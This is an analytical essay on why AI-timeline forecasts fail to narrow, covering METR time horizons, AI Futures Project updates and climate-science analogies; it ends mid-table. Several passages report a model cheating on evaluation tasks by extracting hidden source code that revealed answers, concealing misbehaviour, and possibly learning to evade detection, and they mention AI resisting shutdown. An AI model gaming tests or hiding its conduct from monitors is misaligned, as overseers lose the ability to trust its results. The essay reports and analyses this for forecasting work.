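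In 2008 Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster used the term "negative learning" for cases where new technical information moves scientists' beliefs away from the right answer. One of their examples was the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in spray cans and refrigerators, release chlorine that destroys ozone.

According to Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole*, an American scientific assessment in 1982 suggested that the world would lose 5–9% of its ozone in 100 years if CFC use kept growing at the 1977 rate. Two years later, another assessment put the eventual loss at only 2–4% if emissions stayed at their 1980 level. The two assessments assumed different emissions, but scientists had also revised the chemistry in their models, which made ozone seem less vulnerable. Many governments decided to wait for more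 research.

In 1985 three British scientists reported that ozone levels over Antarctica in October had fallen by about 30%. No study had predicted such a loss in that place or season. The models had left out chemical reactions on the surface of cloud particles, so better measurements of the reactions they did include could not have revealed the danger.

Oppenheimer and his co-authors also simulated negative learning about climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They took a model of the climate and the economy and added a hidden feedback that strengthened warming once temperatures had risen by 1°C. Simulated scientists who were unaware of the feedback used Bayes' rule to update their estimates every decade from 2000.

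In a run where the true sensitivity was 3°C, the scientists mistook the feedback for greater sensitivity, so their range narrowed around a higher value. Even so, their projections of future warming were too low. The 100-year projections they made in 2080 had larger errors than those they made in 2000, despite 80 more years of data.

In another case, from population forecasting, American demographers after the Second World War mistook a temporary rise in births for a lasting change. AI forecasters could make the same mistake with the faster growth in time horizons since 2024. If that growth came from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, each new model would make them more confident in a rate that was about to end. They could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a lasting speed-up as temporary.

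One safeguard is to keep some probability for "something else". Suppose the gambler with the 60% coin had reserved 5% for the possibility that the chance of heads was some other number, with all numbers equally likely. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the probability of this catch-all would have risen only to 9%. After 600 heads in 1,000, it would have been above 99.99%. AI forecasters have far less data. titotal had only 11 points when fitting curves to METR's time horizons in 2025, so a catch-all could take years to gain much probability.

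### Evidence that widens a range whatever it shows

Some people give a range of probabilities instead of a single one when they know very little. In 1993 Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published a study of dilation, an odd consequence of this approach in which the range grows whatever the evidence turns out to be.

Someone tosses two coins and hides them. The first is fair, so its chance of heads is exactly 50%. The second is biased, and an onlooker knows only that its chance of heads is between 10% and 90%. A helper looks at both coins and tells the onlooker whether they match.

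If the helper says the coins match, the fair coin shows heads only if the biased one does, so its chance of heads is now between 10% and 90%. If the helper says they don't match, the fair coin shows heads only if the biased one shows tails, which gives the same range. The onlooker knew before the helper spoke that either answer would widen the exact 50% to that range.

This does not contradict the law of total variance, which applies to a forecaster with a single set of probabilities. If the onlooker assumed that the biased coin had a 70% chance of heads, the fair coin's chance of heads would become 70% after a match and 30% after a mismatch. A match and a mismatch are equally likely, so the average is still 50%. The range widens only because the onlooker considers every possible bias without judging which is more likely.

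An AI forecaster could face the same problem with a tip from an anonymous insider. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a company already has an Automated Coder, but knows only that the insider is right somewhere between 10% and 90% of the time. Whether the insider says the company has one or says it doesn't, the forecast widens from 50% to a range of 10–90%.

Philosophers worry about dilation because it seems to give people a reason to avoid free information. It should not worry most AI forecasters, because they usually publish a single distribution. It also largely disappears once the forecaster knows a source does better than chance. If the insider is right between 60% and 90% of the time, a confirmation gives a range of 60–90% and a denial gives 10–40%. Checking the insider's earlier claims would therefore be more useful than collecting new ones.

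### Measurements that depend on the scoring

Doubts about reliability matter more when they affect the field's main measurements. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and obtained three very different time horizons from the same set of runs. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

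The last column of the table shows how long the horizon would take to reach 2,000 hours, or about a working year, if it doubled every 131 days.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval | Years until 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 2.7 |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 1.7 |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | About 1 or less |

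METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

Each way of scoring attempts that involve cheating has a drawback. Counting them as failures could make the horizon too short, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes could make it too long, because ordinary work rarely has a hidden answer to find. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

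How cheating is scored also affects which scenario the result supports. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February. By late June, that would have grown to about 19 hours if it doubled every 207 days, or about 36 hours if it doubled every 89 days. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the 11.3-hour estimate favours the slow scenario by nearly 4 to 1, while the 71-hour estimate favours the fast one by about 2 to 1. A forecaster who can't decide how to score cheating therefore learns almost nothing about the speed of progress from this test.

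The shortage of long tasks makes the problem worse. METR (2026) enlarged its test suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success on tasks of different lengths, and the model's horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For the strongest models, that point depends heavily on the 31 long tasks. If a model passed 16 of them, its success rate on them would be 52%, but reclassifying four of those passes as cheating would reduce it to 39%.

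Older tests have become hard to interpret for other reasons. Sarma and colleagues write that GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU when the test came out in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s, too close together for the test to distinguish them. When researchers hid one of the answer choices, GPT-4 guessed it 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Forecasters therefore need to know whether a high score reflects knowledge or memory of the test.

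### People who read the same data differently

People who agree on a measurement may still disagree about what it implies. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people on opposite sides of the dispute worked together to find out why they disagreed. The 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The median estimate was 20% in the concerned group, all specialists, and 0.12% in the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters.

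Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. The participants looked for cruxes, which were questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that learning the result would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point on average.

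The study was small, and people may be poor at predicting how they will change their minds. But the result is plausible because much of the disagreement was about events after 2030. When the institute asked about a wider set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the median estimate was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The groups disagreed much less about whether AI might eventually do great harm than about whether it would cause a catastrophe this century.

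Two people can also disagree more after seeing the same evidence. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour, but found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents, because OpenAI would then probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

Suppose Ingrid and Tomas both think there is a 20% chance that the next model is dangerous, and tests then find little misbehaviour. Both think a safe model would have a 60% chance of this result. Ingrid trusts the monitoring and thinks a dangerous model would have only a 20% chance of this result, so her estimate falls to 8%. Tomas expects a dangerous model to hide its behaviour and thinks it would have a 90% chance of this result, so his estimate rises to 27%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly,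 but the new data has widened the range of their estimates.

Economic data can be just as ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues cite Danish research that found very little effect of AI on the labour market up to early 2024. People who expect AI to spread slowly can take this as confirmation. Others point to the "productivity J-curve", the theory that companies must spend years reorganising and training staff before a new technology raises their output. Both views predict small effects at first, so the Danish data are consistent with either.

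A rise in the share of AI research done by AI would also be ambiguous. It might mean that progress is about to accelerate or, as Sarma and colleagues note, that researchers need the extra help just to maintain their current pace. The speed of progress would be better evidence than the share of automated work.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI forecasting may resemble a young science in which researchers do not yet agree on what counts as evidence. If so, more data alone may not settle the main disputes. The comparison probably overstates the problem for near-term progress, where people with different views can still agree on a test and a deadline. It is more convincing for questions such as whether superhuman AI would remain under human control, because people have not agreed on any observation that would answer them early.

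### Forecasts that change the outcome

AI forecasts can also affect their own accuracy. Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. But a forecast of rapid progress could alarm governments enough that they slow it down.

Better knowledge of the technology can therefore make its date harder to predict. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in 2032, with a standard deviation of 4 years, if nobody deliberately slows development. The forecaster thinks a slowdown would delay it by ten years, and gives that a 5% chance. The overall variance is:

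4² + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 20.75

New results then reduce the first standard deviation to 2 years, but they also show that powerful AI is close, which raises the chance of a slowdown to 40%. The variance becomes:

2² + 0.4 × 0.6 × 10² = 28

The forecaster's standard deviation has risen from 4.6 years to 5.3, even though the uncertainty about the technology has halved. A forecaster who publishes only a date that assumes no slowdown, as Lifland and colleagues do, can report that the standard deviation fell from 4 years to 2. But a government planning for the actual date also needs to consider what it and other governments might do.

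If people react to the published number itself, an accurate forecast has to allow for their reaction. Imagine that a milestone has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every ten percentage points in a published forecast lead governments to take action that lowers the chance by five. A forecast of 80% would reduce the real chance to 40%. Publishing 40% instead would provoke a weaker reaction and leave a chance of 60%. Only one number comes true after people have read it:

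f = 80% − 0.5 × f, so f ≈ 53%

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a published forecast can remain accurate after people react to it, as long as their reactions change smoothly with the forecast. Finding that forecast requires knowing how people will react. Forecasters can learn this for elections, where they publish hundreds of polls, but they have little experience of how governments respond to forecasts of AGI.

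### Why climate sensitivity took forty years

Climate sensitivity is probably the best-known example of a range that did not narrow. In 1979 an American committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The committee based the range mainly on two climate models, which gave about 2°C and 4°C, and added half a degree at each end. In 2013 the IPCC gave the same range.

Scientists had learned a great deal in between, including how confident they could be in the range. Charney's committee gave no probability for its range, whereas the IPCC gave at least a 66% chance that the true value lay inside it. New data can therefore strengthen the support for a range without narrowing it.

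Individual experts sometimes gave much narrower ranges. In *Certainties and Uncertainties*, Sarofim (2026) recalls a 1995 study in which the expert with the lowest estimate of climate sensitivity was also extremely sure of it, and considers that expert completely wrong.

The range finally narrowed around 2020. A large team under the climate scientist Steven Sherwood put the sensitivity at 2.6 to 3.9°C with a probability of 66%, and in 2021 the IPCC gave 2.5 to 4°C, half the width of its earlier range. No single measurement was responsible. The team combined three kinds of evidence:

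- Physical processes, especially how clouds respond to warming. Satellite data and detailed simulations suggested that clouds would probably make warming worse.
- The warming since the nineteenth century. This is hard to interpret alone, because air pollution has hidden some of the warming and the oceans have delayed it.
- Ancient climates, including the last ice age. A very high sensitivity would have made the ice age colder than the geological evidence suggests.

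These estimates have mostly different sources of error, so combining them is much more informative than repeating one of them. Together, the three kinds of evidence also made a climate sensitivity below 2°C hard to defend, because an error in one could not account for the other two.

AI forecasting lacks most of the conditions that made this possible. Climate sensitivity changes little while scientists study it, but the date of AGI depends partly on future decisions, as does the amount of warming by 2100. Sarofim reports that best estimates of warming by 2100 have fallen substantially, mainly because cheaper renewable energy has reduced expected emissions.

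Climate scientists also had physical laws that connected their measurements to the quantity they wanted to estimate, and ancient climates on which to test their ideas. AI forecasters have no tested rule of this kind and no earlier arrival of AGI to study. Benchmarks, revenue and reports from AI companies mostly describe the same few companies and models, so they are not fully independent evidence. Some quantities behind an AI forecast, such as the returns to research effort, are more like climate sensitivity. Researchers could estimate them in several independent ways, though the returns may change as AI improves.

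### New editions that do not settle down

Projections do not necessarily converge when they are updated regularly. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial regulators, publishes climate scenarios that banks use to test how they would cope with climate policy and climate damage. *How certain can we be about NGFS Climate Scenarios?* (Pui, Werner and colleagues, 2026) compares four successive releases across five scenarios, three models and 254 variables, including steel production, energy demand and investment.

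To measure the effect of new releases, the study kept the model and scenario the same, set every path to the same value in 2020, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest paths across the four releases. For 2025, this gap was larger than the gap between scenarios for 85 to 90% of the variables. Over the whole period to 2050, it was larger for about half of them. A bank that compared all five scenarios in a single release would have missed much of the variation.

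Even the figures for past years differed between the four releases. In one model, steel production in 2020 was about 1.7 billion tonnes in the first release, nearly 2 billion in the third, and slightly less than that in the fourth. The model's figure for 2050, however, was over 20% higher in the fourth release than in the third.

Some of these results are less striking than they sound. The scenarios have little time to separate by 2025, so almost any revision can exceed the gap between them. Pui and colleagues also found that revisions exceeded the gap between models for about half of the variables in 2025, but they compared four releases with only three models. The gap between the highest and lowest of four values is typically about a fifth larger than for three, even if releases and models vary equally.

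The study measures how much the releases differ from one another, not how accurately each predicted what happened, so the newest release may be the most accurate even though the series has not converged. Carbon prices and total emissions changed relatively little from one release to the next because policy targets largely determine them in the models, so their stability is not evidence that governments will meet those targets.

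## Whether forecast ranges shrank between 2025 and late 2026

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, then updated its forecasts in December 2025 and in April, August and November 2026. Mostly the same people made each forecast, and they usually explained why they had moved their dates, so readers can often tell whether new data or a new model caused the change.

### How the AI Futures Model works

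The group's first model, which titotal criticised, forecast a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than an Automated Coder (AC). In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the automation of AI research in three stages:

1. AI takes over a company's coding. The original version of the model extends METR's time horizon until it reaches the length that an AC is assumed to need. It adjusts the curve for changes in the growth of computing power and staff, for the help that AI already gives researchers, and for the possibility that each doubling is easier than the last.
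2. AI acquires "research taste", which means skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. It is shorter if AI already has good taste when the AC arrives, and longer if a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the benefit of faster coding.
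3. AI improves itself without human researchers. Progress accelerates if AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. Otherwise it slows until the company gets more chips.

Some model runs go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months, while others stall before reaching it. In December, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

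Each author chooses values for the uncertain inputs, runs the model many times and then adjusts the result by judgement. In December Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for an AC. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and AI companies might run short of training data. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. A change to the equations, the inputs or the final adjustment can therefore change a published date.

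### Five editions of the forecast

The table gives the authors' own forecasts, including their adjustments. Dates for different milestones are not comparable, because a SAR normally comes after an AC.

| Edition | Milestone | Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland | 2030 | – |
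| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | – |
| December 2025 | AC | Lifland | Mid-2032 | Mid-2027 to 2085 |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | – |
| April 2026 | AC | Lifland | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | Halstead | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| August 2026 | AC | Lifland | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
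| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 | – |
| August 2026 | SAR | Lifland | About 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | All authors | Likely during 2027 | – |

Kokotajlo's SAR date in November was at least a year earlier than his SAR date in August. Comparing the November SAR date with his August AC date would hide this shift, because those two dates are almost the same.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario, and other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests reading *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

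The next table lists what was new in each update.

| Update | New evidence | Changes to the model or its use |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Mattered less than the new model | New treatment of how AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding |
| April 2026 | METR's enlarged set of tasks; results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Shorter doubling times; Kokotajlo lowered the horizon that an AC needs |
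| August 2026 | Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers; AI companies' revenue | Two new ways to set the AC requirement; an allowance for the time it takes to retrain models; forecasts explicitly assume no slowdown |
| November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic | A filter that keeps runs matching the report; several simpler extrapolations |

### Data and remodelling before November

The December update moved the group's median forecast for full coding automation three to five years later. The team attributes most of this shift to how it now models research automation, and says that remodelling changed its views more than new evidence did, so a reader who saw only the later dates could have wrongly concluded that AI progress had slowed. Kokotajlo's intuition was that full coding automation was no more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

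In April the forecast dates moved about a year and a half earlier, mainly because of new data. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the time horizon had been growing faster than they expected. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both thought it was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now chose 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Part of that revision came from METR's switch to a new set of tasks, which changed the measurements of existing models as well as adding new ones.

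Kokotajlo also made a change based on judgement. He had assumed that an AC would need a time horizon of three years at 80% success, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. A simple calculation suggests that the shorter doubling time mattered more than this change. If the horizon starts at 1.5 hours and grows exponentially, the shorter doubling time brings a three-year horizon 18 months closer, and lowering the requirement to one year saves another six months. In the actual model, the horizon grows faster than exponentially, so the forecast dates moved by less than the combined 24 months.

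For the August update, Lifland and colleagues looked for alternatives to the time horizon. Their favourite was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the amount above 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the AC in May 2028.

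This method avoids having to decide what time horizon an AC needs, but nobody knew the current uplift well:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | AC date under Kokotajlo's other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR experiment with software developers | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average answer in a survey of Anthropic staff | Autumn 2027 |

Neither the experiment nor the survey could narrow this range much. METR (2026) warned that many developers had stayed out of its experiment because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. It had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time people who used several AI agents at once. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey at Anthropic for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard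 to give calibrated estimates of their own speed-up.

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the methods based on uplift, revenue and the time horizon all gave him similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs for all three himself. The team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed its existing views, though it tried not to look at the results first. Halstead, by contrast, lowered his model's nearly 90% chance of an AC arriving by January 2035 to 80% because it felt too confident to him.

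The three authors used the same model and had read much the same evidence, yet their 80% intervals for an AC were 3, 23 and 43 years wide. All three intervals began in the first half of 2027, so the authors disagreed mainly about how much probability to assign to very late dates.

Lifland's interval was about 14 years narrower in August than in December, almost entirely because the late end moved from 2085 to 2070. New data may not explain all of the narrowing, because in August the team also decided that its forecasts would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, the team had not been consistent about whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown. Excluding slowdowns removes some late dates even without new evidence about AI.

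### Grading *AI 2027*

The team also compares the pace of events with its published scenario. In April Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed, which implied an AC in 2028. By August the estimate was 70 to 90%. The team calculated that 75% would mean an AC in mid-2027 and 60% would mean early 2028.

The higher grade does not necessarily mean AI progress sped up. For August the team dropped some old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, and began estimating uplift inside AI companies separately from uplift for the public.

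A single percentage also hides large differences between the predictions. Second Thoughts published an objection that uplift had reached only 17% of what the team predicted, and that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The team answered that the revenue of leading AI companies had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is a closer measure of real usefulness than a benchmark score, but it can also grow because a company wins customers from a rival or uses more of its computing power to serve customers.

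Some of the scenario's political predictions were less accurate. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's leading AI projects by mid-2026, but in August the team thought this had probably not happened. Public concern about AI, as measured by one survey, had also grown much less than predicted.

In November the team put AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario, after its earlier grades had put it far behind. Part of the change came from better access to Anthropic's data, because outsiders had been guessing at a quantity that only the companies could observe.

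### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

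From this and other evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times.

The result depended partly on models the public had not seen. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi notes that, without these models, the data could still fit a one-time jump with the Mythos preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. In the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic got an acceleration of 1.7 instead of 1.9 when it left them out.

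Six months earlier, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reasonably thought it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might have caused the jump. METR's data later showed more models continuing the faster trend, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

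The cause of the acceleration was harder to identify. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not account for how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October, although other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects in informal polls. Those using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate from a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

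Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the report of about 100 pages that METR gave it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". If that analysis uses the same index and staff surveys, it will be only partly independent of METR's.

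METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, so it had a commercial reason to appear to be progressing rapidly, but also a reason to avoid alarming regulators. Neither incentive shows that the estimate is wrong.

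METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). One of Anthropic's safety thresholds is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic did not believe that its models had reached it. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

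Some of what surprised forecasters in November had therefore probably happened by July. When the AI Futures team updated its forecasts in August, it relied on public information that made Anthropic's progress look slower than it was.

### From a doubling to a date

The AI Futures Model needs an estimate of how much AI itself has sped up progress, which Lifland and colleagues put at a factor of 1.7. Two calculations from METR's figures give roughly this value. An acceleration of 1.9 adds 0.9 to the original speed, and 80% of that is 0.72, which gives a factor of 1.72. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The same methods give about 1.2 to 2.6 when applied to METR's wider range.

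A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires more than a 1.7-fold gain in employees' productivity, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If progress depends equally on labour and experiments, it rises with the square root of productivity when computing power stays the same, so employees would have to be 2.9 times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast. Under the same assumption, if the staff's reported factor of 12 were accurate, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast, which is above METR's range.

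The team used several methods to turn the new estimate into a date for a SAR, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown:

| Method | Main evidence | SAR date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to a speed-up of 1.7 | METR's report | February 2027 (median) |
| Extension of the recent growth in research taste | METR's report | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of research speed-up per index point | Staff reports or METR's report, with the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
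| Extension of the share of research tasks that AI automates | Anthropic's internal ratings | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Assumes that the feedback sustains itself | 2027 |
| Extension of self-reported productivity | Staff surveys | Mid-2028 |

The methods give similar dates, but most of the evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. If its employees and its index both overstate how useful AI is, several of the methods will give dates that are too early.

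Adding the May data point made the filtered dates later because it removed many of the runs in which the speed-up had risen rapidly from almost nothing. In most runs that reached 1.7 by November, the speed-up was growing extremely quickly. A run that already had a speed-up of 1.2 in May needed less growth to reach 1.7, so it was usually further from a SAR.

### Whether the filter shows learning or a wrong model

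In August even the most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. A result that unlikely does not alone prove the model wrong, because a good forecaster who makes 25 predictions should expect about one, and the team had made many.

If the true process is among the runs, filtering is a legitimate way to learn, because the few runs that reached 1.7 would have had the right inputs and it would be right to discard the slower ones. But if the model family is misspecified, the remaining runs may have matched METR's estimate for the wrong reason.

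The forecasters can test this by checking what else the surviving runs predict. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste had reached the level of a median human researcher by September 2026. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in August that give this some support, putting Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. It is less clear whether AI is as good at choosing a direction for months of open-ended work. If it is not, the filtered model may estimate the speed-up correctly but explain it wrongly.

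METR's estimate also has error. Suppose the true speed-up is 1.7 in 4% of runs and about 1.25 in the rest. If METR's reported result is five times as likely with a speed-up of 1.7 as with 1.25, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up from 4% to only 17%. Reaching 50% would take a likelihood ratio of 24. A filter that treats 1.7 as exact discards all the slower runs.

A forecaster might reasonably go much further than 17%, because the low prior came from a model that could be wrong. If Kokotajlo had put a 10% chance on the model being wrong in August, and a speed-up of at least 1.7 had a 30% chance in that case, then seeing such a speed-up would raise the probability that the model was wrong to 45%. The filtered date of February 2027 would apply only to the other 55%, and the 45% would need a separate and probably wider forecast.

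The authors examined different inputs and changes to the model's structure, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion about why the model had been wrong. One of their leading explanations concerns coding AI that is close to an AC. They also kept the existing input ranges when they filtered the runs, so the February date does not include whatever correction the model turns out to need.

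The December 2025 version of the model moved the group's dates later, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The group interpreted METR's report on this speedup as showing that it was larger than *AI 2027* had predicted. If METR is right, the older model was closer on this point, even though its equations had more faults.

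Lifland's adjustments had also gone in the wrong direction on this measure. In December and again in August, he moved his AC date later than his model's to allow for unknown mistakes, but the first large mistake to appear was that the model had predicted progress that was too slow. His reasoning could still be sound for other parts of the forecast, and there may still be delays between the current systems and an AC.

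### Contrary readings of the new evidence

Naam argues that forecasters should rely on records of how people use AI at work. He says METR and the AI Futures team have often made accurate predictions, but thinks the gap between their curves and real performance is growing. He bases this on data from OpenAI and Google, and uses little or nothing from Anthropic because it had not published equally detailed records.

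A growing gap between AI's horizon on benchmarks and its horizon on real work would matter much more than a constant one. The table assumes a 12-hour horizon on benchmarks and a tenth of that on real work. Its figures are invented, apart from the doubling times.

| Horizon | Doubling time | Years until 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 131 days | 2.6 |
| Real work, with a constant gap | 131 days | 3.8 |
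| Real work, with a growing gap | 207 days | 6.1 |

Naam and METR could both be right. METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks, while Naam is concerned with the length of the messy tasks AI can complete at OpenAI and Google. AI could double the pace of research by helping people with thousands of short tasks. That would support METR's estimate of the present but make it less certain that AI will soon manage research alone. METR's interviews give some support to this, since Anthropic's staff said that AI mainly assists them, but METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon become more important.

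The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano point out that a company's progress can speed up without any self-sustaining feedback if it pays for more staff, data, experiments and AI agents. METR's finding about training compute only partly answers this objection, because a company can also spend more on running models it has already trained. Some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI may have required a large increase in this spending, which cannot grow at the same rate forever. Published figures for what Anthropic spends on its research agents would help show how much of the speed-up it could maintain on a fixed budget.

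METR also cautions that its index uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other kinds of work. In addition, progress may have been unusually slow during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025. If an index normally rises by 13 points a year but rose by only 10 a year in that period, a recent rise of 20 points a year would look like a doubling when it was really about 1.5 times the normal rate.

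Progress could also be faster than forecast, because further automation might speed up research even more. METR found no sign of a major shortage of ideas, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in that conclusion, because its view of these possible limits had changed several times during the investigation.

The early replies differed mainly in how much people had changed their minds. thezvi thought the new forecasts were moving in the right direction, but worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also thought forecasters should have changed their forecasts months earlier. Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x in September, in the technical document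 for Claude Opus 5.5.

His criticism is fair if those forecasters had ignored the company's claims, but weaker if they had discounted them because the company was reporting on itself. An independent investigation whose findings match a company's claim is useful evidence even when none of its numbers are surprising.

### Metaculus and the expert panel

Metaculus provides a longer series with many more forecasters. In the 2025 copy of its question on the first weakly general AI system, the median was November 2027, and the middle half of the probability ran from December 2025 to June 2032. By 26 July 2026, the median was about nine months later, at August 2028.

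Some of this apparent move towards slower progress would have happened anyway, because December 2025 passed without the community treating the question as settled. That ruled out the earliest quarter of the old forecast. If forecasters had removed those dates and kept the rest in proportion, the new median would have been at the old 62.5th percentile, probably in 2029 or 2030. The actual median was earlier, so the community had probably shifted towards the earlier of the remaining dates, though different people may also have joined the forecast.

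The same thing can happen with any forecast of a date. Each month without the event rules out some early dates, so a forecaster who learns nothing else will move the median later. The range can then narrow at the early end or stretch at the late end, depending on how the remaining probability was spread over later dates.

The AI Futures team sometimes forecast later dates than the public forecasts did. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project noted that a combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030. Lifland's median for an AC, which needs much narrower abilities than AGI, was then mid-2032.

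The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a far wider range for AGI, with the middle half alone spanning 26 years. They all answered in the spring of 2026, so their answers do not show whether that range had grown or shrunk. Asking them the same question again would show whether METR's report changed their central date, their late dates or neither.

The table covers each series only for the dates with comparable figures. The changes show how certain people became, not how accurate they were.

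| Series | Movement of the median | Change in the range |
|---|---|---|
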